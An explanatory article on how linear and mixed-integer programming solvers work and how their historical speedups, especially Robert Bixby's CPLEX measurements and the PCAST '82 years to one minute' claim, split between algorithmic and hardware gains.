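# Algorithms versus hardware in the speedup of linear and mixed-integer programming solvers

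## What linear and mixed-integer solvers do, and how their speed is compared

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function of many variables subject to linear constraints. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Airlines use these models to schedule crews, electricity companies to schedule power stations, and manufacturers to plan production. Software packages that solve LPs and MIPs, such as CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, are called solvers.

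Solvers and the computers that ran them both became enormously faster between the late 1980s and the 2010s. Several well-known figures divide the combined gain into a part from better software and a part from faster machines. Most of the early figures come from Robert Bixby, a mathematician at Rice University who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi. To judge the figures, a reader needs to know roughly what a solver does as it runs and what an "average speedup" is an average of.

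### Linear programs

Suppose a workshop makes desks and bookcases. A desk earns $50 and takes 6 hours of machine time and 1 hour of finishing. A bookcase earns $40 and takes 4 hours of machine time and 2 hours of finishing. Each week the workshop has 24 machine hours and 6 finishing hours. With x for desks and y for bookcases, the problem is:

- maximize 50x + 40y
- subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 (machine hours)
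- and x + 2y ≤ 6 (finishing hours)
- with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

On a graph, the plans that satisfy every constraint fill a four-sided area, the feasible region, with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). Plans of equal profit lie on a straight line, and a higher profit means a parallel line further out. As the line moves outward, the last part of the region it touches is a corner or a whole edge, which has a corner at each end, so it is enough to compare corners. Their profits are $0, $200, $210 and $120, so the best plan is 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases. The workshop finishes the half-built bookcase the following week.

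Listing every corner quickly becomes impractical as models grow. A model with fifty variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, and no other constraints has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Solvers use three main methods that avoid listing them all.

The **primal simplex** method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges, improving the objective as it goes. In the workshop example, it might start at (0, 0), move along the desk axis to (4, 0), then follow the machine-hours line to (3, 1.5). Moving along either edge from that corner would lower the profit, so the method stops there. Mathematicians have built problems on which it takes exponentially many steps, but it usually takes far fewer on practical models. Even so, the first application to a non-trivial problem, a diet model with 77 variables, took 120 person-days (Bixby 2012, *A Brief History of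 Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*).

The **dual simplex** method, which C. E. Lemke published in 1954, starts outside the feasible region. It moves between points where constraint lines cross, and at each of them the profit is at least as high as any feasible plan could earn. Each step repairs a violated constraint and gives up some profit, and the first feasible point it reaches is optimal. The method is useful when someone adds or tightens a constraint in a problem that has already been solved. If the workshop decides to make at most one bookcase, the old answer (3, 1.5) breaks the new rule, and one step along the machine-hours line leads to the new optimum, (3⅓, 1), worth $206.67. Solvers used the dual method almost only for such restarts until around 1990, when it emerged as a general-purpose method. *Optimization and OR* (Grötschel, 2024), a lecture on the field's history,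 names it as the most frequently used LP method today.

The **barrier** method, also called the interior-point method, stays away from the edges. It replaces the constraints with penalties that grow without limit as a plan gets close to breaking one. For the workshop, it would maximize

50x + 40y + μ [ln(24 − 6x − 4y) + ln(6 − x − 2y) + ln x + ln y],

where μ is a positive number that the solver gradually shrinks. Each logarithm plunges towards minus infinity as its constraint runs out of slack. For any given μ the best point lies strictly inside the region, and as μ goes to zero these points trace a curve to the best corner. The solver follows the curve in a fairly small number of steps, but at each step it must solve a large system of linear equations. Narendra Karmarkar's paper of 1984 set this line of work going. Because the method ends near a corner and not on it, solvers usually add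 a "crossover", a short run of simplex steps that lands on the exact corner.

None of the three methods is fastest on every model. Bixby's lecture slides, *Linear Programming* (2022), report that an airline crew-scheduling model with 837 constraints and about 1.3 million variables took 93 seconds to solve with primal simplex, 416 with dual simplex and 26 with barrier. Dual simplex, which Grötschel calls the most used method, was the slowest here. Commercial solvers therefore include all three, and either choose among them by rules of thumb or run several in parallel. This means a solver's measured time depends on which method it is allowed to use. In his LP study, Bixby ran all three on each model and kept the fastest time, a choice he concedes is debatable.

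### When some variables must be whole numbers

If the workshop can sell only finished furniture, x and y must be whole numbers, and the problem becomes a MIP. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) writes the general form of a MIP as finding the vector x that minimizes cᵀx subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u, with some or all entries of x integer. Without the integer condition, the problem is an ordinary LP, called the "relaxation" of the MIP.

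Rounding the relaxed answer, (3, 1.5), does not give the best whole-number plan. Rounding up to (3, 2) breaks both constraints, and rounding down to (3, 1) gives a legal plan worth $190, but another legal plan is worth more.

Solvers instead use branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig described in 1960. No whole-number plan can earn more than the relaxation's $210. Since the relaxation gave y = 1.5, and no whole-number plan has y strictly between 1 and 2, the solver splits the problem into one copy with y ≤ 1 and another with y ≥ 2, and solves the LP for each. It keeps splitting until the LP for every remaining copy gives a whole-number plan, is infeasible, or has an optimum no better than a whole-number plan already found.

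| Added limits | Best LP plan | Profit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x = 3, y = 1.5 | $210 | split on y |
| y ≥ 2 | x = 2, y = 2 | $180 | whole numbers; first candidate |
| y ≤ 1 | x = 3⅓, y = 1 | $206.67 | split on x |
| y ≤ 1, x ≤ 3 | x = 3, y = 1 | $190 | better candidate |
| y ≤ 1, x ≥ 4 | x = 4, y = 0 | $200 | best plan; nothing left to search |

The answer is four desks and no bookcases. Finding it took five LPs, which form a tree and are called nodes. Each node below the top one is its parent's LP with one limit added, and the dual simplex method is good at restarting from the parent's solution after such a change. A faster LP method therefore speeds up the MIP solver.

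The gap at any point in the search is the difference between the value of the best plan found so far and the highest ceiling still open. After the second row of the table, the best plan is worth $180 and the highest ceiling is $210, so the gap is $30. Many users stop the solver when the gap is small enough for their purposes. A gap of zero proves that no better plan exists, and speed comparisons normally measure how long the solver takes to reach it, within a small tolerance.

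In the worst case, the search tree doubles in size with each extra yes-or-no variable, and faster processors can't offset that growth for long. Most of the improvement in MIP solvers has come from making the tree smaller, chiefly through three additions to the basic search.

**Presolve** simplifies the model before the search begins. If the workshop's model also contained the rule "at most ten desks", presolve would delete it, because the machine hours already limit desks to four. Presolve can also settle problems that branch and bound alone would never finish. Bixby's 2015 slides give a small example: maximize x + y + z subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and z = 0, where x and y are whole numbers of any size, positive or negative. The relaxation gives ½, but the true answer is 0. Branch and bound never proves this. When it limits x to at most 0, y rises to ½, and when it then requires y to be at least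 1, x drops to −½. This continues forever, with the ceiling stuck at ½. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 to get x + y ≤ ½ and, because a sum of whole numbers cannot be ½, rounds the limit down to 0, which solves the problem before the search begins. Bixby found the same difficulty in a customer's model with only 51 variables, where 32 million nodes and 1.4 days of computing improved neither the plan nor the ceiling.

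**Cutting planes** are extra constraints that remove fractional plans but keep every whole-number one. In the workshop example, a solver can derive one by halving the machine-hours constraint to get 3x + 2y ≤ 12, then adding the finishing constraint, x + 2y ≤ 6. The sum is 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y must be a whole number, it can be at most 4. Adding x + y ≤ 4 to the original LP cuts off the corner (3, 1.5). The best corner is then (4, 0), which is the right answer, so the solver doesn't need to branch. Ralph Gomory developed general procedures for deriving such cuts around 1958 to 1960.

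**Heuristics** are quick searches for good plans that come with no guarantee. One of the simplest is rounding, which here turns (3, 1.5) into (3, 1) and gives the solver a plan worth $190 before it branches. The solver can then discard any part of the tree whose ceiling is $190 or less. In a model with thousands of variables, a good early plan can let the solver skip very large parts of the tree.

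Together these techniques can greatly reduce the number of nodes a solver has to search. On one supply-chain model in Bixby's slides, the 1997 release of CPLEX searched 489,870 nodes to find the best plan and prove it optimal, while the 2007 release needed 12. Node counts help separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains, because a faster processor searches the nodes sooner but does not reduce their number.

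Crediting the gain to particular ideas is harder. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bixby and his colleague Edward Rothberg switched off one family of cuts at a time, because the families interact too much to be judged in isolation. Removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest family, hurt performance the most. But if two kinds of cut do overlapping work, removing just one has little effect, so the losses from such an experiment do not add up to the combined value of all the cuts.

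### Two kinds of speedup, and their product

The algorithmic speedup is the old software's solving time divided by the new software's, on the same machine. The hardware speedup is the old machine's solving time divided by the new machine's, with the same software. The term "algorithmic" is slightly imprecise, because this speedup reflects everything that changed between two releases, including new mathematics, tidier code, better use of memory and better default settings. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) more precisely attributes the gain in MIP software to "mathematical and implementation improvements".

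Measuring an algorithmic speedup requires running old software on a newer machine. Bixby did this in late 2007 by recompiling twelve releases of CPLEX for a bank of identical computers.

Suppose a model takes 10,000 seconds with the old software on the old machine. The old software on the new machine takes 500 seconds, and the new software on the new machine takes 10. The hardware speedup is 10,000 / 500 = 20, the algorithmic speedup is 500 / 10 = 50, and the total is 10,000 / 10 = 1,000, which is 20 × 50. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) reports the same two speedups as rounded averages for MIP and multiplies them in the same way.

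For a single model timed in this order, multiplying the two speedups gives the true total, because the 500 seconds appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancel. When the two factors come from different experiments, such as solver tests for the algorithmic speedup and published processor ratings for the hardware speedup, their product equals the true total only if new hardware speeds up old and new software by the same factor, which is often untrue. Several of the famous totals were calculated this way. Bixby's 2022 slides label theirs "Algorithm × Machine", and nobody timed the 1988 software on a 1988 computer against the new software on a new one across the whole set of models.

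Speedup factors multiply but percentages add, so the usual way to express a factor's contribution as a percentage is its log share, which is the logarithm of the factor divided by the logarithm of the total speedup. If algorithms and hardware each contribute a factor of 1,000 to a total speedup of 1,000,000, each has a log share of 3/6, an even split. If the factors are 100,000 and 10, the log shares are 5/6 and 1/6, or about 83% and 17%, although one factor is ten thousand times the other. The base of the logarithm makes no difference. Log shares can also be understood as shares of the total number of doublings. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so in the even split algorithms and hardware each contribute about ten.

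A log share is a share of the doublings in speed, not of the time saved, so "half the progress" means half the doublings. If two speedups of 1,000 times each act in turn on a job of 1,000,000 seconds, the first cuts it to 1,000 seconds, saving 999,000, and the second cuts it to one second, saving 999. Whichever speedup comes first accounts for 99.9% of the time saved, although the two are equal. Log shares don't depend on the order, which makes them the fairest way to turn a product of speedups into percentages.

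### Averages, time limits and test models

Speedups vary widely between models, so a headline figure is an average, nearly always the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n speedups. For speedups of 1, 10 and 100, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary average is 37, mostly because of the 100.

The geometric mean gives consistent results whichever solver is the baseline, which is a better reason to use it than that it reduces the effect of large values. Suppose solver A is ten times faster than solver B on one model and ten times slower on another. A's speedups over B are 10 and 0.1, and their ordinary average is 5.05. B's speedups over A are 0.1 and 10, which have the same average, so each solver appears to be about five times faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

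Very short runs cause a smaller problem, because a drop from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds counts as a tenfold speedup even though users would barely notice it. Some benchmarks therefore use a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every time before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. COIN-OR's *Resource Timings* (2011) used one for five LP solvers. With a shift of 10 seconds, for example, the two times become 10.1 and 10.01, which differ by less than 1%.

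Time limits distort the results much more. Old solvers would run for months or years on some models, so testers stop each run at a fixed time limit and usually record an unsolved model as having taken exactly that long. Bixby's MIP tests used a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. If the old solver needed 3,000,000 seconds and the new one needs 30, the true speedup is 100,000 but the recorded one is 1,000. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI compared the solver record with progress in AI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They considered the measured gain conservative because they expected the limit to cut off the older, weaker solvers more often.

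The average speedup depends partly on how testers treat models that neither solver finishes. Bixby compared two releases only on models that at least one of them had solved. If one solver is 100 times faster than another on two models and neither finishes two others, the geometric mean is 100 when the unsolved pair is left out and 10 when each counts as a ratio of 1. Leaving them out is defensible, since nobody knows their true ratio, but the average then excludes models that people wanted to solve and neither solver finished.

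Developers tune their solvers on public test collections such as MIPLIB, which dates from 1992, so some of a measured gain may not carry over to other models. Huang and colleagues call this overfitting "the elephant in the room". They cite work in which developers brought an old version of CPLEX to the top of a public benchmark's ranking by adjusting its settings to that benchmark. Bixby drew his models from a private library that he and his colleagues had collected from companies and universities over almost twenty years. Such a library is probably closer to real use than a public collection, but harder for outsiders to check.

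### CPLEX, Gurobi and Robert Bixby

Bixby spent the first part of his career on pure theory. In 1983 he began writing an LP program for his classes, to run on the new IBM personal computers. Its first sale was in 1987, to the oil company Amoco. After failing to find research funding for LP computation, he founded CPLEX Optimization with Janet Lowe in 1988 (Gurobi's biography of him gives 1987). The first version of CPLEX came out in 1988 and solved only LPs. A MIP solver followed in 1991, which is why histories of LP speed and MIP speed start in different years. The French software company ILOG bought the business in 1997, and IBM has owned CPLEX since 2009.

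Bixby stayed at ILOG for some years after the sale. In 2008 he founded a competitor, Gurobi, with Zonghao Gu and Edward Rothberg, two former leaders of the CPLEX development team. In *Gurobi Optimization*, Rothberg explains that the name combines the first two letters of each founder's surname. Gurobi 1.0 appeared in 2009, and Bixby was the company's chief executive until September 2015.

He was therefore selling solvers, or working for a firm that sold them, throughout the period in which he measured their progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that he had an incentive to show large gains. Through the same work he had the old releases, the customers' models and the knowledge to get twenty-year-old code running again, a combination hardly anyone else had. There is no sign that he misreported a timing. The incentive would more plausibly have affected the choices any tester has to make about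 which models to include, when to stop the clock and which of several methods to count.

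## The planning model behind the claim of 82 years cut to one minute

The best-known figure for solver progress appeared in *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts who advise the US president. A box on page 71 attributes the figure to Martin Grötschel of the Zuse Institute in Berlin. According to Grötschel, a benchmark production planning model would have taken 82 years to solve as a linear program in 1988, with that year's computers and algorithms. In 2003 it took about one minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the speedup and hardware for 39%.

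The 82 years must be an estimate, since a run that began in 1988 would end in 2070. PCAST's wording, "would have taken", is consistent with an estimate, but PCAST does not explain in the passage how anyone arrived at the number.

The PCAST passage names only Grötschel, but the figures almost certainly come from Bixby. For years Bixby's lectures included a test of one production planning model, with the same start and end years, a final time of about a minute and a speedup of 43,500. The passage also cites Grötschel for an algorithmic speedup of roughly 30,000 for MIP, and Bixby had measured 29,530 over nearly the same years. Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012) acknowledge in their lecture slides, *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, that much of their material came from Bixby.

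### The test

The model has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby ran three releases of CPLEX on it, all on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, an ordinary desktop processor of the time. He started the oldest release in Houston on 13 November 2002. According to his 2015 slides, it had been running for 8 days when he was in Berlin, 15 when he was at Dagstuhl, 19 when he was in Amsterdam, and 23 when he was back in Houston. It finished in mid-December.

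| Release | Year | Solving time | Speedup over CPLEX 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 | 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 | 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 | 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The last entry in the table is 29.8 days, or 2,574,720 seconds, divided by 59.1 seconds, which gives about 43,566. The table also shows that the gain was spread over several versions. CPLEX 9.0 was about 91 times faster than CPLEX 5.0, and speed roughly doubled each year on average, both in the nine years before 1997 and in the six years after.

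This test is an unusually clean measurement of software speedup on one model. Every run used the same machine, and Bixby let the old release run to the end, so no time limit lowered the measured speedup. The test did not measure any speedup from hardware.

### How a month became 82 years

The 82 years appears to be Bixby's measured time of 29.8 days multiplied by an assumed hardware speedup of 1,000, which gives 81.6 years. Neither PCAST nor Bixby's slides show this calculation, but the other numbers fit it. Dividing 82 years by exactly one minute gives 43.1 million, which matches PCAST's "roughly 43 million". Dividing that by 1,000 gives about 43,000, which would explain why PCAST printed a slightly lower figure than Bixby's 43,500.

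Bixby also converted his overall estimate of LP progress, a factor of 5,300,000, into a length of time to make it easier to picture. In his 2022 slides, he gave it as two months of computing cut to about one second.

The source of the factor of 1,000 is less clear. PCAST attributes it to processor speed but cites no measurement. It may just be a rule of thumb, since the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, gives a factor of 1,024 over 15 years. Bixby estimated that machines became 1,600 times faster over almost the same period. The 82 years would have been about 131 with his factor, and 41 with a factor of 500.

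The number in the claim that people are most likely to quote is thus the least certain. The comparison between software and hardware is more reliable, because the hardware factor would have to be more than forty times too low for hardware to have contributed more than software to the speedup on this model.

### Whether a 1988 computer could have run it

The calculation assumes that a 1988 computer would have solved the model the same way as the Pentium 4, only 1,000 times more slowly. To do so, it would have needed enough memory to hold the model.

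Bixby's slides do not give the number of nonzero coefficients, which largely determines how much memory an LP needs. Two large LPs in Borndörfer and Grötschel's lecture have about 2.5 and 3 nonzeros per variable. At three per variable, the planning model would have about 4.75 million. A solver typically needs 12 bytes for each nonzero, 8 for the value and 4 for its position, which makes 57 megabytes. The profit or cost of each variable and its upper and lower limits add another 38 megabytes. The total is roughly 95 megabytes, not counting the solver's working space.

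A typical workstation of 1988 had far less memory. Even in 1993, each processing element of the Cray T3D supercomputer had only 16 or 64 megabytes, as Koch notes in the slides for *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*. A workstation would have had to keep most of the model on disk and fetch it piece by piece. When the mathematician John D. Cook quoted the PCAST passage on his blog, one reader commented that memory is about a million times faster than disk, and that much of the older work on algorithms went into moving data between the two. The figure of 82 years is probably too low for such a machine, and CPLEX 1.0 may not have been able to load the model.

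A few supercomputers had enough memory for the model, such as the Cray-2, released in 1985 with up to 2 gigabytes. But supercomputers were also much faster than workstations, so the run would probably have taken well under 82 years on one. The 82-year figure assumes a machine with a supercomputer's memory and a workstation's speed.

A planner with the same factory in 1988 would have written a smaller, cruder model than this one. LP software of the late 1980s could not solve LAU2, a notorious airline problem with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. The planning model has about 90 times as many constraints and 236 times as many variables. Bixby (2002) believed that the models people regularly solved by then would have been unimaginable ten years earlier.

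Specialists could also change the method when a model was too big. In 1989 American Airlines released a crew-scheduling LP with 837 constraints and more than 12 million variables. Bixby and four colleagues solved it on a Cray Y-MP by "sifting". They solved the LP for a small subset of the variables, used the result to find omitted variables that could improve the plan, added those, and repeated. No LP they solved along the way had more than about 45,000 variables, and the whole computation took 247 seconds. "The algorithms of the day" therefore included more than the first release of CPLEX, although sifting suits models with few constraints and a vast number of variables, so it might not have helped with the planning model.

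### "Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm!"

Below the results, the 2015 slides have the remark "The algorithm: Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm!" Bixby's 2017 and 2022 slides omit it. The 1988 release must have used primal simplex, since Bixby added the dual method to CPLEX later. The exclamation mark makes sense only if the 2003 release also used primal simplex. The most natural reading is that all three runs used it, and that Dantzig's method itself became 43,500 times faster.

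That is possible because "primal simplex" is the name of a general procedure that leaves many choices open, including the pricing rule, which decides which edge to follow from each corner. In the workshop example, Dantzig's original rule starts with desks because a desk earns $50 and a bookcase earns $40. The steepest-edge rule divides each profit by the length of the step, which counts changes in unused hours as well as in output. One desk uses 6 machine hours and 1 finishing hour, so its step has length √(1² + 6² + 1²), or about 6.2, and earns about $8.10 per unit of length. One bookcase uses 4 machine hours and 2 finishing hours, so its step has length √(1² + 4² + 2²), or about 4.6, and earns about $8.70 per unit. Steepest edge therefore starts with bookcases. With two products, both rules reach the best corner in two moves, but on a large model a better rule can take far fewer moves.

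LAU2 shows how much such choices can matter. In 1987 Bixby ran CPLEX on it for seven hours on a Cray X-MP without finding a feasible plan. The cause was degeneracy, in which more constraints than necessary meet at one corner, so the simplex method can take many steps without leaving that corner. After he added a way to handle degeneracy, the same method could solve the model, though slowly. Later, with CPLEX 3.0, he timed the dual simplex method under two pricing rules on one machine. Dantzig's rule took 2,440 seconds, about nine times as long as the 273 seconds steepest edge took.

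Other gains come from presolve and from the linear algebra inside each step, which Cook credits with many of the speedups in optimization. Bixby did not break down the factor of 43,500 by source.

If all three runs used primal simplex, this test shows no algorithmic progress under a definition that counts only the replacement of one named method by another. PCAST's factor of 43,000 depends on a broader definition that includes improvements to an existing method. That definition is reasonable, since steepest edge is a mathematical idea and not just tidier code. But many readers of the box probably pictured a new method replacing an old one, whereas on this model the old method seems to have been kept and improved.

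### How far one model can be trusted

The speedup on this one model is enough to refute the view, widely held in the mid-1980s by Bixby's account, that LP software had progressed about as far as it could. But it doesn't show how much a typical user gained, and it probably overstates that gain. Bixby's average LP speedup for almost the same period was 3,300, about a thirteenth of the figure for the planning model. Compared with a hardware speedup of 1,000, the average is about three times as large, while the planning model's figure is more than forty times as large.

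The choice of model can even change which method looks best. Borndörer and Grötschel list three LPs under the heading "strange examples", with these solving times in seconds:

| Model | Primal simplex | Dual simplex | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| patrick1 | 1,900 | unfinished after 10,009 | 3,111 |
| aflow_2000_50 | 6,752 | unfinished after 10,054 | 1,938 |
| ts.log-bundle | 31 | 163 | unfinished after 10,069 |

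Primal simplex is more than 300 times faster than barrier on the third model but more than three times slower on the second, so testing only one of them would give a misleading comparison. The lecturers chose these models because they are unusual, so the differences are larger than is typical, but the relative speed of whole solvers also varies by model. Before the MIPLIB 2010 test collection was released, the three main commercial MIP solvers had roughly equal average times on it. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* reports that the fastest of them was still up to 1,000 times faster than the slowest on individual models.

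Bixby does not explain in his slides why he chose this planning model. Lecturers naturally pick striking examples, and a month-long run that shrinks to a minute is one. That is fine as long as the audience takes it as an example.

### From one example to a general law

PCAST called the planning model "just one example", but it is the only evidence PCAST gives for LP. It appears in a box titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", which asserts, before citing Grötschel, that in many areas gains from algorithms have vastly exceeded gains from processors. PCAST was also arguing for more government investment in computing research, as it announced in *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Releases Report*.

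Later versions dropped the qualifications. By 2012 a paraphrase had prompted a thread on the website Skeptics Stack Exchange, *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*. The answer there calls the paraphrase a misquotation that lacks context, and describes the original as "far less exciting". This is fair to Grötschel, whose claim concerned one model, but too kind to PCAST, which had already made the general claim in its title and opening.

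The wording became even less precise when people cited the figure in discussions of AI. The blog post *Algorithms outpace Moore's law for AI* (2018) repeats a passage from the trade publication EE Times that describes the benchmark production planning model only as "a linear programming problem". The blogger then asks whether AI might arrive much sooner than people expect. PCAST had been more careful about progress in AI. It believed that algorithms for speech recognition, translation and chess had improved remarkably over the previous decade, but it did not quantify the improvement because much of it was in the quality of the results, not the time they took.

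## Average gains in linear programming, 1988 to 2004

Besides timing the planning model, Bixby measured average progress over hundreds of linear programs. Software and hardware contributed almost equally to the average gain between 1988 and 2004.

### The 2002 study and its 2004 update

In *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (Operations Research, 2002), Bixby used successive releases of CPLEX to measure LP progress since 1987. He concluded that algorithms and machines had each become about three orders of magnitude faster, for a combined speedup of about six orders of magnitude. He estimated that a model that might have taken a year to solve ten years earlier now took less than 30 seconds (quoted in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*). A year is about 31.5 million seconds, so this is a speedup of slightly more than a million.

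In their lecture slides *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (2003), Bixby and Rothberg explain that one test could not cover more than ten years, so they combined several. They give no reason for this limit, but an obvious one is that a model the 1988 release could solve would take a modern release a tiny fraction of a second, while a model hard enough to test the modern release could take the old one months. The total is therefore a chained speedup, the product of the average speedups from successive comparisons, and no single set of models went through the whole chain.

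The largest test used 680 LPs from real applications. To compare two methods, the testers ran both on every model, with a four-day limit for each, and took the geometric mean of the 680 ratios of running times. A comparison of CPLEX releases from 1997 and 2001 used 677 models, probably almost the same collection. The 2001 release was 2.3 times faster on average, but over 20 times faster on models with more than 500,000 constraints.

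Bixby updated the totals in 2004:

| | 1988 to 2002 | 1988 to 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 2,360 | 3,300 |
| Machines | 800 | 1,600 |
| Total | about 1,900,000 | 5,280,000 |
| Log share of algorithms | 54% | 52% |

The algorithmic factor grew by 40% in the update, and a single release could account for that. Bixby and Rothberg credit CPLEX 9.0, from 2003, with making primal simplex 1.2 times faster and dual simplex 1.7 times faster. Bixby's 2012 history misprints the final multiplication as 3,300 × 2,000, which equals 6,600,000. The total he gives, 5,280,000, is 3,300 × 1,600, using the factor he lists for machines just above it.

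Bixby describes the algorithmic gain as "far in excess" of the hardware gain, which is too strong. The algorithmic factor of 3,300 is 11.7 doublings in 16 years, or one every 16 months, and the hardware factor of 1,600 is 10.6 doublings, or one every 18 months. The algorithmic gain was about twice the hardware gain, so an error of a factor of two in either number could erase the difference. The 2002 conclusion that algorithms and hardware each contributed three orders of magnitude is a better summary.

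The hardware factor could be wrong by that much. Bixby labels it "workstations → PCs" in his slides, but he doesn't name the machines or explain how he compared them, either there or in the 2012 history. He may have used published processor ratings, as he did elsewhere in the history to compare an IBM PC with a mainframe. The popular version of Moore's law gives a factor of about 1,625 over 16 years, so the estimate of 1,600 is plausible but hard to check.

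The measured gain also depends on the choice of CPLEX, and Bixby claims only that "at least one LP code" improved this much. CPLEX grew out of a classroom program for PCs, and PC programs of the mid-1980s were well behind the best mainframe software. In tests published in 1986, the PC solver LINDO was 166 times slower than IBM's MPSX/370. Bixby estimates that the mainframe was only about 15 times faster than the PC, so the LINDO software accounted for a further factor of about 11. If CPLEX 1.0 was still behind the best mainframe programs in 1988, part of its 3,300-fold gain came from catching up with them. The mainframe programs had serious weaknesses too. Grötschel and a colleague, Olaf Holland, complained that even MPSX struggled with some of their LPs. According to Bixby, these had only about 1,500 constraints and 2,500 variables and took almost three hours to solve, if they could be solved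 at all.

### One method in 1988, the best of three later

The 1988 results use primal simplex on every model, while the later results use the fastest of the three methods. Some of the speedup therefore comes from having three methods to choose from.

Choosing the fastest method for each model can produce a large speedup even when no method is faster than the others overall. Suppose there are three methods and three models. Each method takes 10 seconds on one model and 100 on the other two, and each is fastest on a different model. Every method has a geometric mean of about 46 seconds, but choosing the fastest one for each model reduces the mean to 10 seconds, a speedup by a factor of about 4.6.

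Barrier and simplex methods were also close on average. Bixby and Rothberg found barrier 1.2 times faster than the better of the two simplex methods. In a later version of *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, Bixby found dual simplex 1.06 times faster than barrier on models with at least 50,000 constraints.

The best of the three was 7.5 times faster than primal simplex alone, according to Bixby and Rothberg. Dividing 2,360 by 7.5 gives an improvement in primal simplex of about 315 times since 1988. On this narrower measure, hardware contributed more than software, with a factor of 800. Dual simplex was 2.6 times faster than primal, so a user who switched to it for every model would have gained a factor of about 820, about the same as from hardware. These calculations are rough because the averages may come from different sets of models.

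Making dual simplex and barrier practical was a large part of the progress, so it would be wrong to replace the published speedup of 3,300 with 315. But 3,300 is the speedup for a user who knows in advance which method will be fastest. A user who doesn't know can run all three at once. On a single processor, this takes about three times as long as running the fastest method alone, which reduces the speedup to about 1,100. With three processors the user gets the full 3,300, but uses three times as much hardware.

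Bixby always included crossover in barrier's solving time, which lowered the figure. He explains that most LPs people solve from scratch are the first step in solving a MIP, and the search that follows must start from a corner.

### What made the solvers faster

Bixby names four of the most important advances from around 1990: dual simplex as a general-purpose method, steepest-edge pricing for dual simplex, better Cholesky factorization for barrier, and much better linear algebra for simplex on large models. Each helps more on large models, but he does not divide the factor of 3,300 among them. Presolve also shortens solving times, though it is not on his list.

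The standard pricing rule for dual simplex repairs the largest violation first. Steepest-edge pricing, as in the primal method, divides each violation by the length of the corresponding step and picks the largest result, so it repairs a violation of 20 with a length of 4 before one of 60 with a length of 30. Recalculating every length at each step would be very slow, but in 1992 John Forrest and Donald Goldfarb published formulas that update the lengths from one step to the next with a modest amount of computation.

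Bixby's timings of the airline model LAU2 under the two rules belong to a comparison that also covered primal simplex and barrier, all with CPLEX 3.0 on one workstation:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, standard pricing | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge pricing | 273 |

Switching from primal to dual simplex gave a speedup of about 11 times, or about 100 times when combined with the ninefold gain from steepest-edge pricing. Before Bixby made these changes, John Gregory of Cray Research had solved LAU2 with an early barrier program called OB1 and recommended giving up on simplex. With standard pricing, barrier would have remained the faster method. A good pricing rule usually saves more time on larger models, because there are more steps to avoid and each takes longer.

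Linear algebra determines how long each simplex step takes. A step involves solving at least two systems of equations, with one equation for every constraint in the model. Nearly all the coefficients are zero. The largest model that Bixby and Rothberg list has 10.8 million constraints, 19.9 million variables and 49 million nonzero coefficients. Only about one in 4.4 million possible coefficients is therefore nonzero, and software that stored all the zeros could not load the model.

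The solutions of these systems often consist mostly of zeros too, but a simple program still checks every position. Bixby credits a method published by John Gilbert and Tim Peierls in 1988, which first traces which positions can be nonzero and then does arithmetic only on those. Suppose a solution has 400 nonzero values. In a model with 1,000 constraints, the method makes this part of the work at most 2.5 times faster. In a model with 400,000 constraints, the gain can approach a factor of 1,000.

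Barrier methods have a different bottleneck, which is solving a system of equations at each step. The number of steps grows slowly with the size of the model. While sifting American Airlines' crew-scheduling LP, Bixby and his colleagues recorded 9 barrier steps on a subproblem with 1,688 variables and 31 on one with 45,083. The solver handles the system at each step by Cholesky factorization, which rewrites a symmetric matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its mirror image. The solver can then find the unknowns one at a time by substitution.

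The factorization eliminates one unknown at a time, and each elimination can turn zeros into nonzeros. The number of new nonzeros depends heavily on the order. Suppose one unknown has links to 1,000 others that have no links to each other. Eliminating it first links every pair of the others, which creates 499,500 new links, while eliminating it last creates none. With 10 others, the bad order creates only 45 new links, so ordering hardly matters in a small model.

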